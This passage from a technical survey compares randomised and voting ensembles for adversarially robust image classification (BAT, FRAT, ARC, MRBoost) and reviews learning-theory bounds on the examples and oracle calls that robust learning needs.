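Good mixture weights cannot make up for poor networks, so Meunier and colleagues also proposed a heuristic that trains both the networks and the mixture weights. For each batch, it attacks the current mixture with ten PGD steps, picks one network at random, and takes a gradient step on that network using the altered images. After about 50 such steps per network, it updates the mixture weights 25 times. With only one network, the procedure is the same as standard adversarial training.

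On CIFAR-10, mixtures of ResNet-18 networks reportedly gained more than one percentage point in robust accuracy over a single network, without losing ordinary accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks, eight times with three and twelve times with four. The time grows quickly because every attack needs gradients from all the networks but improves only one of them.

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduced this computation with Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT), which updates every network on each altered batch. Each network takes a gradient step on its own average loss, and Hedge uses the same losses to adjust the mixture weights. With a Hedge step size of 1, two equally weighted networks with losses of 1.0 and 1.2 would have weights of 0.55 and 0.45 after one update.

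The attacker in FRAT also randomises. Ideally, it draws an alteration with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{loss}/\beta)$, which favours harmful alterations without always choosing the worst one. FRAT approximates these draws with noisy PGD, which adds a little Gaussian noise at every step. In theory, the loss is averaged over all the mixtures since the start of training, but in the image experiments Xie and colleagues attacked only the current mixture.

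### What FRAT's theorem covers

Xie and colleagues prove that play approaches a mixed equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem concerns a continuous-time version of the game that begins with a probability density over every possible setting of the parameters. In this version the density shifts towards better networks at a speed $r$, while the networks themselves move by gradient descent at a speed $\gamma$. After time $T$, the total that the two players could gain by changing strategy, with the attacker's penalty for non-uniform choices included, is at most

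$$\frac{K+d\,\big(1-\ln d+\ln(r(U+G)T)\big)}{rT}+\frac{\gamma}{2}(U+G)^2T+\frac CT .$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $U$ is the highest possible loss, $G$ limits how fast the loss changes, and $K$ and $C$ depend on the starting point.

The middle term grows with time unless $\gamma$ is tiny, so the stated rate requires $\gamma$ to be of order $1/T^2$. A network then travels a total distance of order $1/T$ at most, so a longer run moves it less. Setting $\gamma$ to zero would make the bound even smaller. The guarantee therefore comes from reweighting the initial networks, and gradient training contributes nothing to it. The rate is faster than Hedge's usual $1/\sqrt T$ because continuous play avoids the error from updating in finite steps.

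A real implementation uses a handful of networks instead of a density over all possible networks. Covering the parameter space with a grid is infeasible, since ten values for each of only ten parameters would require $10^{10}$ networks, and a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. The experiments used two to four networks, and gradient descent had to move their parameters far from their starting values before they performed well. The theorem therefore does little to explain why FRAT might work in practice.

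### The comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Xie and colleagues tested all these methods with ResNet-18 networks and two versions of Auto-PGD. One version raises the cross-entropy, and the other raises the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes and does not depend on the overall scale of the scores. The combined attack uses both versions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

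| Method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy attack | CIFAR-10, DLR attack | CIFAR-10, combined | CIFAR-100, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| BAT, 2 networks | 80.6 | 53.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 22.5 |
| Alternating heuristic, 2 networks | 79.6 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 23.7 |
| Alternating heuristic, 4 networks | 79.2 | 50.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 24.2 |
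| FRAT, 2 networks | 81.1 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 23.9 |
| FRAT, 4 networks | 81.6 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 49.4 | 25.5 |

BAT has the highest accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and the lowest under the combined attack. Its second network learned from cross-entropy attacks. BAT beat the single network by 3.6 points under that attack, but changing the attacker's loss was enough to put it 2.6 points behind.

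The heuristic of Meunier and colleagues also did slightly worse than a single network on CIFAR-10, although they had reported a gain. Xie and colleagues trained with the TRADES loss, which the original experiments did not use, so the gain may depend on the training loss. On CIFAR-100 the heuristic did better than a single network by up to one point.

FRAT with four networks gained 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. A training step on CIFAR-10 took 0.72 seconds for the single network and 1.50, 2.24 and 3.19 seconds for two, three and four networks, so the time per step grows roughly in proportion to the number of networks. On CIFAR-100, the times for two to four networks were 1.63, 2.30 and 2.87 seconds. The paper also gives 1.63 seconds for the single network, which is probably a misprint.

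### Why the usual attack flatters a mixture

All of these evaluations attacked the mixture by following the gradient of its average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this method can fail even for two linear classifiers, though it seems reasonable because the attacker does not know which network it will face.

Consider an input at the origin with a positive label, and two equally likely classifiers with scores $1-x_1$ and $1-x_2$. Each is right when its score is positive. The attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.2. That is enough to fool either classifier, but fooling both at once would take a distance of 1.41.

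| Altered input | Score of the first classifier | Score of the second | Average cross-entropy | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.85) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0 |
| (1.2, 0) | −0.2 | 1 | 0.56 | 1/2 |

The diagonal move has the highest average loss but fools neither classifier. An evaluator who used it would record a robust accuracy of 100% on this input, when the true figure is 50%. More PGD steps or random starts would not help, because the attack would still maximise the average loss rather than the number of classifiers fooled.

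Dbouk and Shanbhag explain the failure in general terms. For linear classifiers with weight vectors $w_i$ and probabilities $\alpha_i$, the gradient of the average loss is $-y\sum_i\alpha_i c_iw_i$, where each $c_i$ lies between 0 and 1. This is the gradient for a single classifier with the weight vector $\sum_i\alpha_ic_iw_i$, so PGD attacks an averaged classifier that the mixture may never use. If the terms cancel, the gradient is zero and the attack stops. Training methods that make the members' gradients point in different directions can therefore raise a mixture's measured robustness without making it harder to fool.

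### An attack designed for mixtures

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative is called ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. The version for linear classifiers deals with the members one at a time:

1. Start with no alteration and sort the classifiers from the most to the least probable.
2. For the next classifier, take the direction that crosses its decision boundary in the shortest distance. Add a step in this direction to the current alteration, long enough to fool the classifier if its boundary is within reach.
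3. Rescale the result to the largest allowed size.
4. Keep the new alteration unless it raises the mixture's expected accuracy, then go on to the next classifier.

In the example, ARC first moves the input to (1.2, 0), which fools the first classifier. It may then switch to an alteration that fools the second, but the expected accuracy cannot rise above 50% again. If all the members classify an input correctly and some allowed alteration would fool at least one of them, ARC is guaranteed to find a harmful alteration, though not necessarily the worst one.

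Dbouk and Shanbhag extended ARC to deep networks and tested BAT on CIFAR-10 with five architectures. Under the usual attack, BAT's two-network mixtures seemed about 15 points more robust than single adversarially trained networks. Under ARC, the mixtures were less robust than the single networks. After testing other training methods, datasets and norms, they concluded that randomised ensembles are more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

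The results for FRAT and for Meunier and colleagues' heuristic may also overstate robustness, because both papers attacked the mixture's average loss and neither used ARC. A single network's average loss is its own loss, so the weakness of this attack does not help the single-network baseline. FRAT's 1.8-point lead on CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly or wholly due to the weak attack.

Meunier and colleagues also found that choosing a version of a mixture by its accuracy under a weak attack can favour a less robust one. When they trained a mixture of five networks, the version from epoch 198 had the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD. Under Auto-PGD with 100 steps, that version had a robust accuracy of 45.3%, while the version from epoch 101 had 47.6%.

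A defence can also be designed for an attacker who sees only the predicted labels. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, train classifiers on different subsets of the input features and use a few of them, chosen at random, for each prediction. They judge the defence by how many queries a successful attack needs. The tests used synthetic data and provide no evidence about an attacker who knows the networks and can compute gradients.

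### Boosting the margin of an ensemble

Instead of drawing one network at random, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, let all the networks vote. They also found an attack that defeats BAT. Their own method, MRBoost, looks for weights $Q$ over classifiers that give the vote a large margin, which is the weighted share of votes for the correct class minus the largest share for any wrong class. The objective is the smallest margin over all training images and all allowed alterations:

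$$\max_Q\ \min_{(x,y),\,y'\ne y,\,\delta}\ \Pr_{h\sim Q}[h(x+\delta)=y]-\Pr_{h\sim Q}[h(x+\delta)=y'].$$

This is a zero-sum game in which the adversary picks an image, a wrong class $y'$ and an alteration. If the game's value is positive, the vote is right on every altered training image. By the minimax theorem, the value is positive exactly when the available classifiers meet a "weak learning" condition. This condition requires that, for every probability distribution over the adversary's options, some classifier chooses the correct class more often than $y'$ by at least a fixed amount. With two classes, this means doing slightly better than a coin flip.

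No individual classifier has to be robust. Suppose an image has three possible alterations, and each of three classifiers is wrong on a different one. The attacker can fool any one classifier, but an equal vote is always right, with a margin of 1/3. An earlier boosting method by Abernethy and colleagues (2021) requires classifiers that each resist every alteration of an image, so its guarantee does not cover this example. Zhang and colleagues prove that no boosting method can guarantee perfect robust accuracy on the training data under a weaker condition than their own.

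The theorem does not show that neural networks meet the condition on real images, or that gradient descent would find the classifier needed in each round. Zhang and colleagues built a practical version for neural networks and report that it outperforms earlier ensemble methods and single large networks. They also derived a margin-maximising version of cross-entropy that improved leading methods for training a single network.

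### Would one larger network do better?

Single networks have reached much higher robust accuracy than any of the mixtures in the table. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues report about 74% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for one large network trained with synthetic images. FRAT's best figure is 49.4% under a weaker attack, though it used much smaller networks and no synthetic data. Network size and data have improved robust accuracy far more than mixing has, but mixing may still be useful, since large networks could also be mixed.

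The small gains also suggest that the networks in a mixture share most of their weaknesses. Suppose four equally likely networks each had a robust accuracy of 47.6% and were vulnerable on the same images, but no single alteration fooled more than one of them. The mixture's robust accuracy would be 86.9%, whereas FRAT reached 49.4%. Meunier and colleagues note that adversarial examples easily transfer from one network to another.

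Whether a mixture outperforms a single network given equal resources depends on which resource is held equal. A randomised mixture of four networks needs no more computation per prediction than one of its members, but it needs four times the storage, and FRAT's training steps took 4.4 times as long. A fair comparison would train a single wider or deeper network with the same amount of compute as the mixture. Xie and colleagues compared FRAT only with a single ResNet-18. Meunier and colleagues observed that a larger architecture, WideResNet-28-10, can produce more robust models, but they did not match its training compute to that of a mixture of smaller networks.

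For ensembles that run every member, a larger single network is also the natural comparison on prediction compute. Zhang and colleagues' result favours the ensemble over a large network, but doesn't show that it would beat one given equal training compute. The case for randomised mixtures is weaker, because BAT's advantage disappeared under better attacks and the remaining gains are one or two points, measured with an attack known to overstate the robustness of mixtures.

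## How many examples and oracle calls does robust learning need?

Most of the guarantees so far limit errors on training images. A classifier can resist every allowed change to those images and still fail on altered versions of new ones, as happens in robust overfitting. Learning theorists have worked out how many examples are enough to prevent this, usually assuming that training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution and that the oracles are exact.

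### A separate Hedge for each training image

In *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) studied an attacker who sees each input and replaces it with one of at most $k$ corrupted versions. In their example, a manager adjusts an employee's reported hours to influence an automatic decision about bonuses. There are two labels, and the classifier may be a random mixture of classifiers, in which case the attacker cannot see which one is currently drawn.

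With $n$ training images, the attacker has $k^n$ joint options. If $k=10$ and $n=50{,}000$, the Hedge bound for a list of that length guarantees an error of at most 0.05 after about 92 million oracle calls. Feige and colleagues avoid the factor of $n$ by giving every image its own set of $k$ weights. In each round:

1. The training oracle returns the classifier $h_t$ with the fewest errors on the weighted corrupted images.
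2. Every corrupted version that $h_t$ gets wrong has its weight multiplied by $1+\eta$.
3. The weights are rescaled so that they sum to 1 for each image separately.

To bound the regret for image $j$, let $F_{t,j}$ be the share of its weight on versions that $h_t$ gets wrong. Let $M_j$ be the number of rounds in which its most damaging version caused an error. The total-weight argument behind Hedge's regret bound applies to each image's $k$ weights separately and gives

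$$M_j\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^T F_{t,j}+\eta T+\frac{\ln k}{\eta}.$$

With $\eta=\sqrt{\ln k/T}$, the last two terms add up to $2\sqrt{T\ln k}$. Averaging over the images and dividing by $T$ then gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{M_j}{T}\ \le\ \frac1{nT}\sum_{j=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^T F_{t,j}+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}.$$

The left side is the mixture's robust error on the training images. The first term on the right is at most the value of the game, because the oracle gives a best response in every round. Getting within $\epsilon$ of that value therefore takes $4\ln k/\epsilon^2$ calls, or about 3,700 in the example, regardless of the number of images. Feige and colleagues state a bound that is $n$ times larger, but averaging their proof over the images removes this factor.

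The attacker's joint score is a sum over images, so Hedge over the joint options would also split into a separate Hedge for each image. The improvement comes from using a step size about $\sqrt n$ times larger than the one derived from the joint bound. Training against an attacker who tailors the corruption to each image thus takes about as many oracle calls as training against one who applies a single corruption to the whole dataset, although the program must store $kn$ weights instead of $k$.

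### From the sample to new data

Feige and colleagues show that, for a finite class $H$ of classifiers, about $\ln(|H|/\delta)/\epsilon^4$ examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the robust error of every mixture on new data is within $\epsilon$ of its robust error on the sample. For a million classifiers, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 2.7 million examples, ignoring constants.

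The bound has a factor of $1/\epsilon^4$ because it must cover all mixtures of classifiers. A mixture behaves much like an equal vote of about $1/\epsilon^2$ classifiers drawn from it, and there are about $|H|^{1/\epsilon^2}$ such votes. The logarithm of this number gives one factor of $1/\epsilon^2$, and estimating each vote's error to within $\epsilon$ gives the other.

In *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) reduced the fourth power to a square and extended the result to infinite classes. Their bound uses the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way. Without an attacker, a class can be learned from examples exactly when $d$ is finite, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $d$.

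Attias and colleagues give a bound of $(kd+\ln(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Halving $\epsilon$ now takes four times as many examples instead of sixteen, but the number grows with $k$. They also extend the algorithm to more than two classes and to numerical predictions.

The dependence on $k$ is much weaker for a single classifier when some member of the class makes no robust errors. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) reports that about $d\ln k/\epsilon$ examples are then enough and credits this bound to the same work by Attias and colleagues. The logarithm comes from a counting argument. The sample has at most $nk$ corrupted images, and a class of VC dimension $d$ can label them in at most $(enk/d)^d$ ways, a number whose logarithm grows only like $d\ln(nk/d)$. If $k$ is infinite, as it is when pixels can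 change by any amount up to a limit, this argument doesn't bound the number of patterns of robust errors.

### Why one classifier from the class can fail

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that some classes of VC dimension 1 have no proper robust learner. A proper learner must return a member of the class, and on these classes it can fail even with unlimited data and even when some member makes no robust errors.

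For example, suppose there are $3m$ images and one classifier for each subset of $m$ of them. Each classifier misclassifies one altered version of each image in its subset and classifies everything else correctly. No two classifiers misclassify the same input, so no pair of inputs can receive all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

Suppose the data consist of $2m$ of these images, all equally likely. The classifier whose weak spots are on the other $m$ images has zero robust error. A learner with $m$ training examples can avoid classifiers that have weak spots on those examples, but it cannot tell which of the remaining images belong to the data. If the $m$ images outside the data are chosen at random, on average at least half of the returned classifier's weak spots are on images in the data. Its expected robust error is therefore at least 25%.

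More examples would solve this problem, so we build such a group of images for every sample size $m$ and put all the classifiers into one class. We also give each classifier its own weak spot on every image outside its group, so that it is not robust there. The VC dimension is still 1, and for every sample size there is a group on which a proper learner fails.

A majority vote of any three classifiers in this class is right on every altered input, because at most one of the three is wrong on any given input. The 2019 paper proves that every class of finite VC dimension can be learned robustly by an improper method, whatever the perturbation sets are. The obstacle to returning one good solution here is that the sample does not contain enough information to identify which classifier is safe, whereas the earlier obstacle was computation.

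The method in the 2019 paper uses a robust training oracle, which returns the classifier in the class with the lowest robust error on a given sample. The method needs on the order of $dd^*/\epsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension $d^*$ is the largest number of classifiers whose answers can take every possible combination as the input varies. It can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$, so the bound can be exponential in $d$. Montasser puts the number of oracle calls at order $n^d$ for $n$ examples, which is $10^{30}$ when $n=1{,}000$ and $d=10$.

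### Boosting an ordinary learner into a robust one

A robust training oracle is a strong assumption, since it already solves the robust problem on the training images. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, showed in 2020 how to build one from an ordinary learner. They assume that some classifier in the class makes no robust errors, and that the learner can reach a weighted error of at most 1/3 on any weighting of the altered images. The procedure is a form of boosting, which combines many mediocre classifiers into an accurate one:

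1. Make a copy of each training image for every allowed alteration, and give all the copies equal weight.
2. Draw a sample according to the weights and run the ordinary learner on it. Repeat this until the weighted error is at most 1/3.
3. Multiply the weight of every copy that the new classifier gets right by a fixed factor below 1, then return to step 2.
4. After about $112\ln(nk)$ rounds, keep a random selection of about $d^*$ classifiers and let them vote.

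Step 3 uses Hedge again to reweight the altered images, treating each image as an option. Because the weighted error never exceeds 1/3 and the regret is small, at most 4/9 of the classifiers are wrong on any altered image, so a majority vote of all of them is right on every one. Step 4 selects enough classifiers to estimate the share that are wrong to within 1/18 on every input at once, so the smaller vote is also right.

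This makes the vote robust on the training images. To make it robust on new images, Montasser and colleagues add an outer layer of boosting. In each outer round, they draw a small sample of altered copies, replace each copy with its original image, and run the procedure above on those originals. The final classifier is a vote of a few of the resulting votes. It can be reconstructed from a small number of training images, yet it is right on all the training images. Such a classifier is unlikely to do badly on new data, because the images not needed for the reconstruction serve as a test.

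The number of examples is of order $d(d^*)^2/\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ and $d^*$ describe the classifiers that the ordinary learner can return. This number does not depend on $k$. The method calls the ordinary learner on the order of $(\ln n+\ln k)^2$ times, plus a small term for the confidence level. With 50,000 images and the three-level pixel changes considered earlier ($\ln k \approx 3{,}375$), each layer takes about 379,000 rounds, and the two layers together need more than $10^{11}$ training runs.

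Montasser and colleagues prove that some dependence on $k$ is unavoidable. For some classes and perturbation sets, any method that relies on an ordinary learner must call it at least $\ln k/\ln(2/\epsilon)$ times. For the same pixel changes and $\epsilon=0.05$, this is about 915 calls.

The method also needs access to all the altered copies, which would be impossible to store. Montasser and colleagues suggest a sampling oracle that draws copies with probability proportional to their current weight and estimates the total weight for each image. Noisy PGD might approximate the draws for a neural network, but it isn't guaranteed to sample from the right distribution.

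### Learning with only an attack oracle

In practice, the trainer usually has an attack oracle, which either finds a harmful alteration of a given image or reports that none exists. Montasser and colleagues show that even an exact oracle and an ordinary learner are not enough for an efficient method. In the worst case, the trainer must call the oracle at least $k$ times, even if the VC dimension is 1 and the learner always finds the classifier with the fewest errors.

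An online learner avoids this dependence. It updates its classifier after each mistake, and some online learners make at most $M$ mistakes on any sequence that some classifier in the class labels correctly. The trainer uses the oracle to attack each new image and gives the learner any harmful alteration the oracle finds. A classifier with robust error above $\epsilon$ withstands attacks on $s$ new images in a row with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon s}$, so the trainer accepts a classifier once it withstands enough attacks in a row. Since the learner changes its classifier at most $M$ times, it must soon produce one that the trainer accepts.

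The resulting bound is $(2M/\epsilon)\ln(M/\delta)$ examples and the same number of calls to each oracle. For example, an online learner with $M=100$ exists for rules that output "yes" if at least one feature in some fixed subset of 100 yes-or-no features is present. With $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, the bound is then about 30,000. The perturbation sets can be infinite, and the trainer does not need them as input.

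The lowest possible $M$ for a class is its Littlestone dimension, which is at least the VC dimension and can be infinite even when the VC dimension is 1. For example, suppose each classifier answers "yes" to every number above some threshold. An opponent can always pick a number inside the interval where the threshold may still lie, and then declare the learner's answer wrong. The learner never stops making mistakes, even though some threshold is consistent with all the labels.

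In 2021 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro returned to learners who do not know the perturbation sets. For an exact attack oracle, they bounded the number of calls by the Littlestone dimension times a factor exponential in $d$ and $d^*$, as Montasser recounts. The online learner again takes the place of the missing robust training oracle. The trainer can go through the training images repeatedly, updating the learner whenever an attack succeeds. After at most $M$ updates, no attack succeeds in a full pass. The bagging method below reduces the exponential factor to a polynomial one.

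### Bagging

Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, trains several classifiers on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. Montasser proves that it makes robust learning as economical in examples as the VC dimension allows in ordinary learning, up to a constant. The procedure calls the robust training oracle about $d^*+\ln(1/\delta)$ times. For each call:

1. Pick a number $t$ at random between $n/4$ and $n-1$.
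2. Draw $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$ training examples.
3. Run the robust training oracle on them and store the classifier.

If some classifier in the class makes no robust errors, the majority vote has a robust error of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/n$ on new data. The previous bound could be exponential in $d$. The oracle calls are also independent, so they can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the one before.

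The proof compares two ways of attacking a classifier $f_S$ trained on a random sample $S$:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{z}\ \Pr_S\big[f_S(z)\ne y\big]\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_S\Big[\sup_{z}\ \mathbf 1\big[f_S(z)\ne y\big]\Big].$$

On the left, the attacker chooses the alteration $z$ before the sample is drawn, so it can be treated as a fixed change to each input. Ordinary VC theory then applies to the changed inputs, and the left side is of order $d/n$, up to a logarithmic factor. On the right, the attacker chooses after seeing the trained classifier, and the error may never approach zero. In the example with weak spots, every trained classifier has weak spots, but a particular altered image is rarely a weak spot of a newly trained classifier. The same difference separates an attacker who knows only a mixture of classifiers from one who also sees which classifier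 is drawn.

A majority vote over many training runs is a deterministic classifier, and by the earlier factor-of-two bound, its robust error is at most twice the smaller quantity, on the left. The trainer has only one dataset, so each run uses a resample of it, which omits any given image about 37% of the time. That image is new to the classifiers trained without it, so the proof uses them to estimate the error on new data. About $d^*$ resamples are enough for the vote to behave like a vote over all possible resamples at every input.

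If no classifier in the class is perfect, one oracle call first finds the largest subset of the sample that some classifier in the class classifies without robust errors. Boosting then combines several bagged votes on that subset. The resulting classifier's robust error exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by at most order $\sqrt{d\ln^2 n/n}$, plus a term for the confidence level.

Montasser also shows that the number of calls cannot be much lower in general. For every $d$ there are classes with $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$ on which any method limited to $d^*-1$ calls can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, even with unlimited data. In these classes, for any $d^*-1$ classifiers, there are two altered inputs with opposite labels to which each classifier gives the same label, so no combination of the classifiers can separate them. With $d=10$, the method needs 2,047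 calls, whereas in ordinary learning a vote of three classifiers is enough to reach the best possible rate.

For linear classifiers, $d^*$ is about the same as $d$, and for some simple neural networks it is at most polynomial in $d$. The exponential number of calls is therefore a worst case.

The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors in the number of examples, and confidence terms. The first two rows compare the result with the best mixture, which may make errors. The others assume that some classifier in the class makes no robust errors.

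| Method | Type of training oracle | Examples | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feige and colleagues | Ordinary | $\ln\lvert H\rvert/\epsilon^4$ | $\ln k/\epsilon^2$ |
| The same, with the bound of Attias and colleagues | Ordinary | $kd/\epsilon^2$ | $\ln k/\epsilon^2$ |
| The 2019 method | Robust | $dd^*/\epsilon$ | $n^d$ |
| Montasser and colleagues | Ordinary | $d(d^*)^2/\epsilon$ | $(\ln n+\ln k)^2$ |
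| Bagging | Robust | $d/\epsilon$ | $d^*$ |

### When the clean examples are adversarial too

All these bounds assume that the original images come from a fixed distribution. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) drops this assumption. In each round, the adversary shows the learner an altered input, and the learner predicts its label. The adversary then reveals an original input that could have been altered to produce the one shown, along with its label. It may choose both after seeing the prediction, but some classifier in the class must correctly label every original and all its allowed alterations.

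The difficulty of this game depends on a new dimension, $L_{\mathcal U}$, which is the greatest possible depth of a certain kind of tree. Each node of the tree holds two original inputs, one for each label, whose perturbation sets overlap. A path down the tree selects one of the two inputs at each node. For every path, some classifier must correctly label all allowed perturbations of the selected inputs.

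The adversary can force $L_{\mathcal U}$ mistakes by showing an alteration that both originals at a node share, then revealing the original whose label the learner did not predict. Ashkezari proves that a learner can guarantee at most $L_{\mathcal U}$ mistakes. Suppose first that the learner knows the two possible originals. For each label, it finds the set of classifiers that would remain consistent if that label were correct, and it predicts the label whose set has the larger dimension. Every mistake then lowers the dimension by at least 1. If it did not, both sets would have trees of the full depth, and joining them under the current node would make a deeper tree than the dimension allows.

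In the actual game, many originals could have produced the input. The learner compares each candidate with label 0 against each candidate with label 1, and predicts a label if a candidate with that label wins all its comparisons. If the prediction is wrong, at least one comparison involving the true original was also wrong, so the same limit on mistakes applies.

If the adversary cannot alter inputs, $L_{\mathcal U}$ is the Littlestone dimension. With alterations it is never larger, because choosing a shared alteration at each node produces an ordinary Littlestone tree. It can be much smaller. For example, if every input can be turned into every other, only classifiers that always give the same answer are robust, and $L_{\mathcal U}$ is at most 1. The bound is this small because assuming that a perfectly robust classifier exists is very restrictive in this case.

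Without that assumption, Ashkezari bounds the regret against the classifier with the fewest robust errors. The optimal expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{TL_{\mathcal U}\ln T}$ and at least of order $\sqrt{TL_{\mathcal U}}$. To achieve the upper bound, the learner runs one copy of the mistake-limited algorithm for every set of at most $L_{\mathcal U}$ rounds in which it might update, and combines the copies with a rule such as Hedge. There are at most $T^{L_{\mathcal U}}$ copies, so the log of that number is at most $L_{\mathcal U}\ln T$. With $T=10{,}000$ and $L_{\mathcal U}=10$, the regret bound is useful, but the learner would need about $2.7\times10^{33}$ copies.

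The learner may also be unsure which alterations the adversary can make. If it has a list of $G$ possible rules, it can run one learner for each and follow the majority, removing learners that make mistakes and starting again when none are left. Ashkezari states a limit of $(L_{\mathcal U}+1)\log_2 G$ mistakes, where $L_{\mathcal U}$ is the value for the true rule. This limit is zero when $G=1$, which cannot be right. Counting the mistake that removes the last learner in each cycle gives $L_{\mathcal U}(\log_2 G+1)+\log_2 G$, which is 43 for eight rules and $L_{\mathcal U}=10$.

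### What the bounds mean for a neural network

A modern network's VC dimension is too large for any of these bounds to guarantee a useful error rate. A class that can fit every labelling of $n$ images has a VC dimension of at least $n$, so $d/n$ is at least 1. Gao and colleagues show that a class that can robustly fit any $n$ well-separated inputs has a VC dimension of at least order $n$ times the number of coordinates. For small colour images, this makes $d/n$ at least about 3,000, ignoring constants. The bagging proof adds a constant factor of about 32,000, multiplied by another constant that the paper leaves unspecified.

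Networks may still generalise. VC bounds hold for every data distribution, including artificial ones like the example with weak spots, and natural images may be much easier. But the bounds cannot predict how many photographs a network needs or explain why one training method overfits less than another.

The bagging theorem suggests trying adversarial training of several networks on resampled data and testing their vote. Its assumptions fail for CIFAR-10, where PGD is not an exact attack, training does not find the most robust network, and standard networks still misclassify many attacked images. The vote could help if the networks have different weak spots, but the networks in the mixtures tested so far seem to share many of them.

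Held-out images give a much better estimate of robust error, because the VC dimension does not matter once the classifier is fixed. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. If the trainer uses the same images to choose among 200 saved versions of a network, the margin grows to 2.1 points. Both margins apply only to the attack used in the test, and a stronger attack could reveal a much higher error rate.
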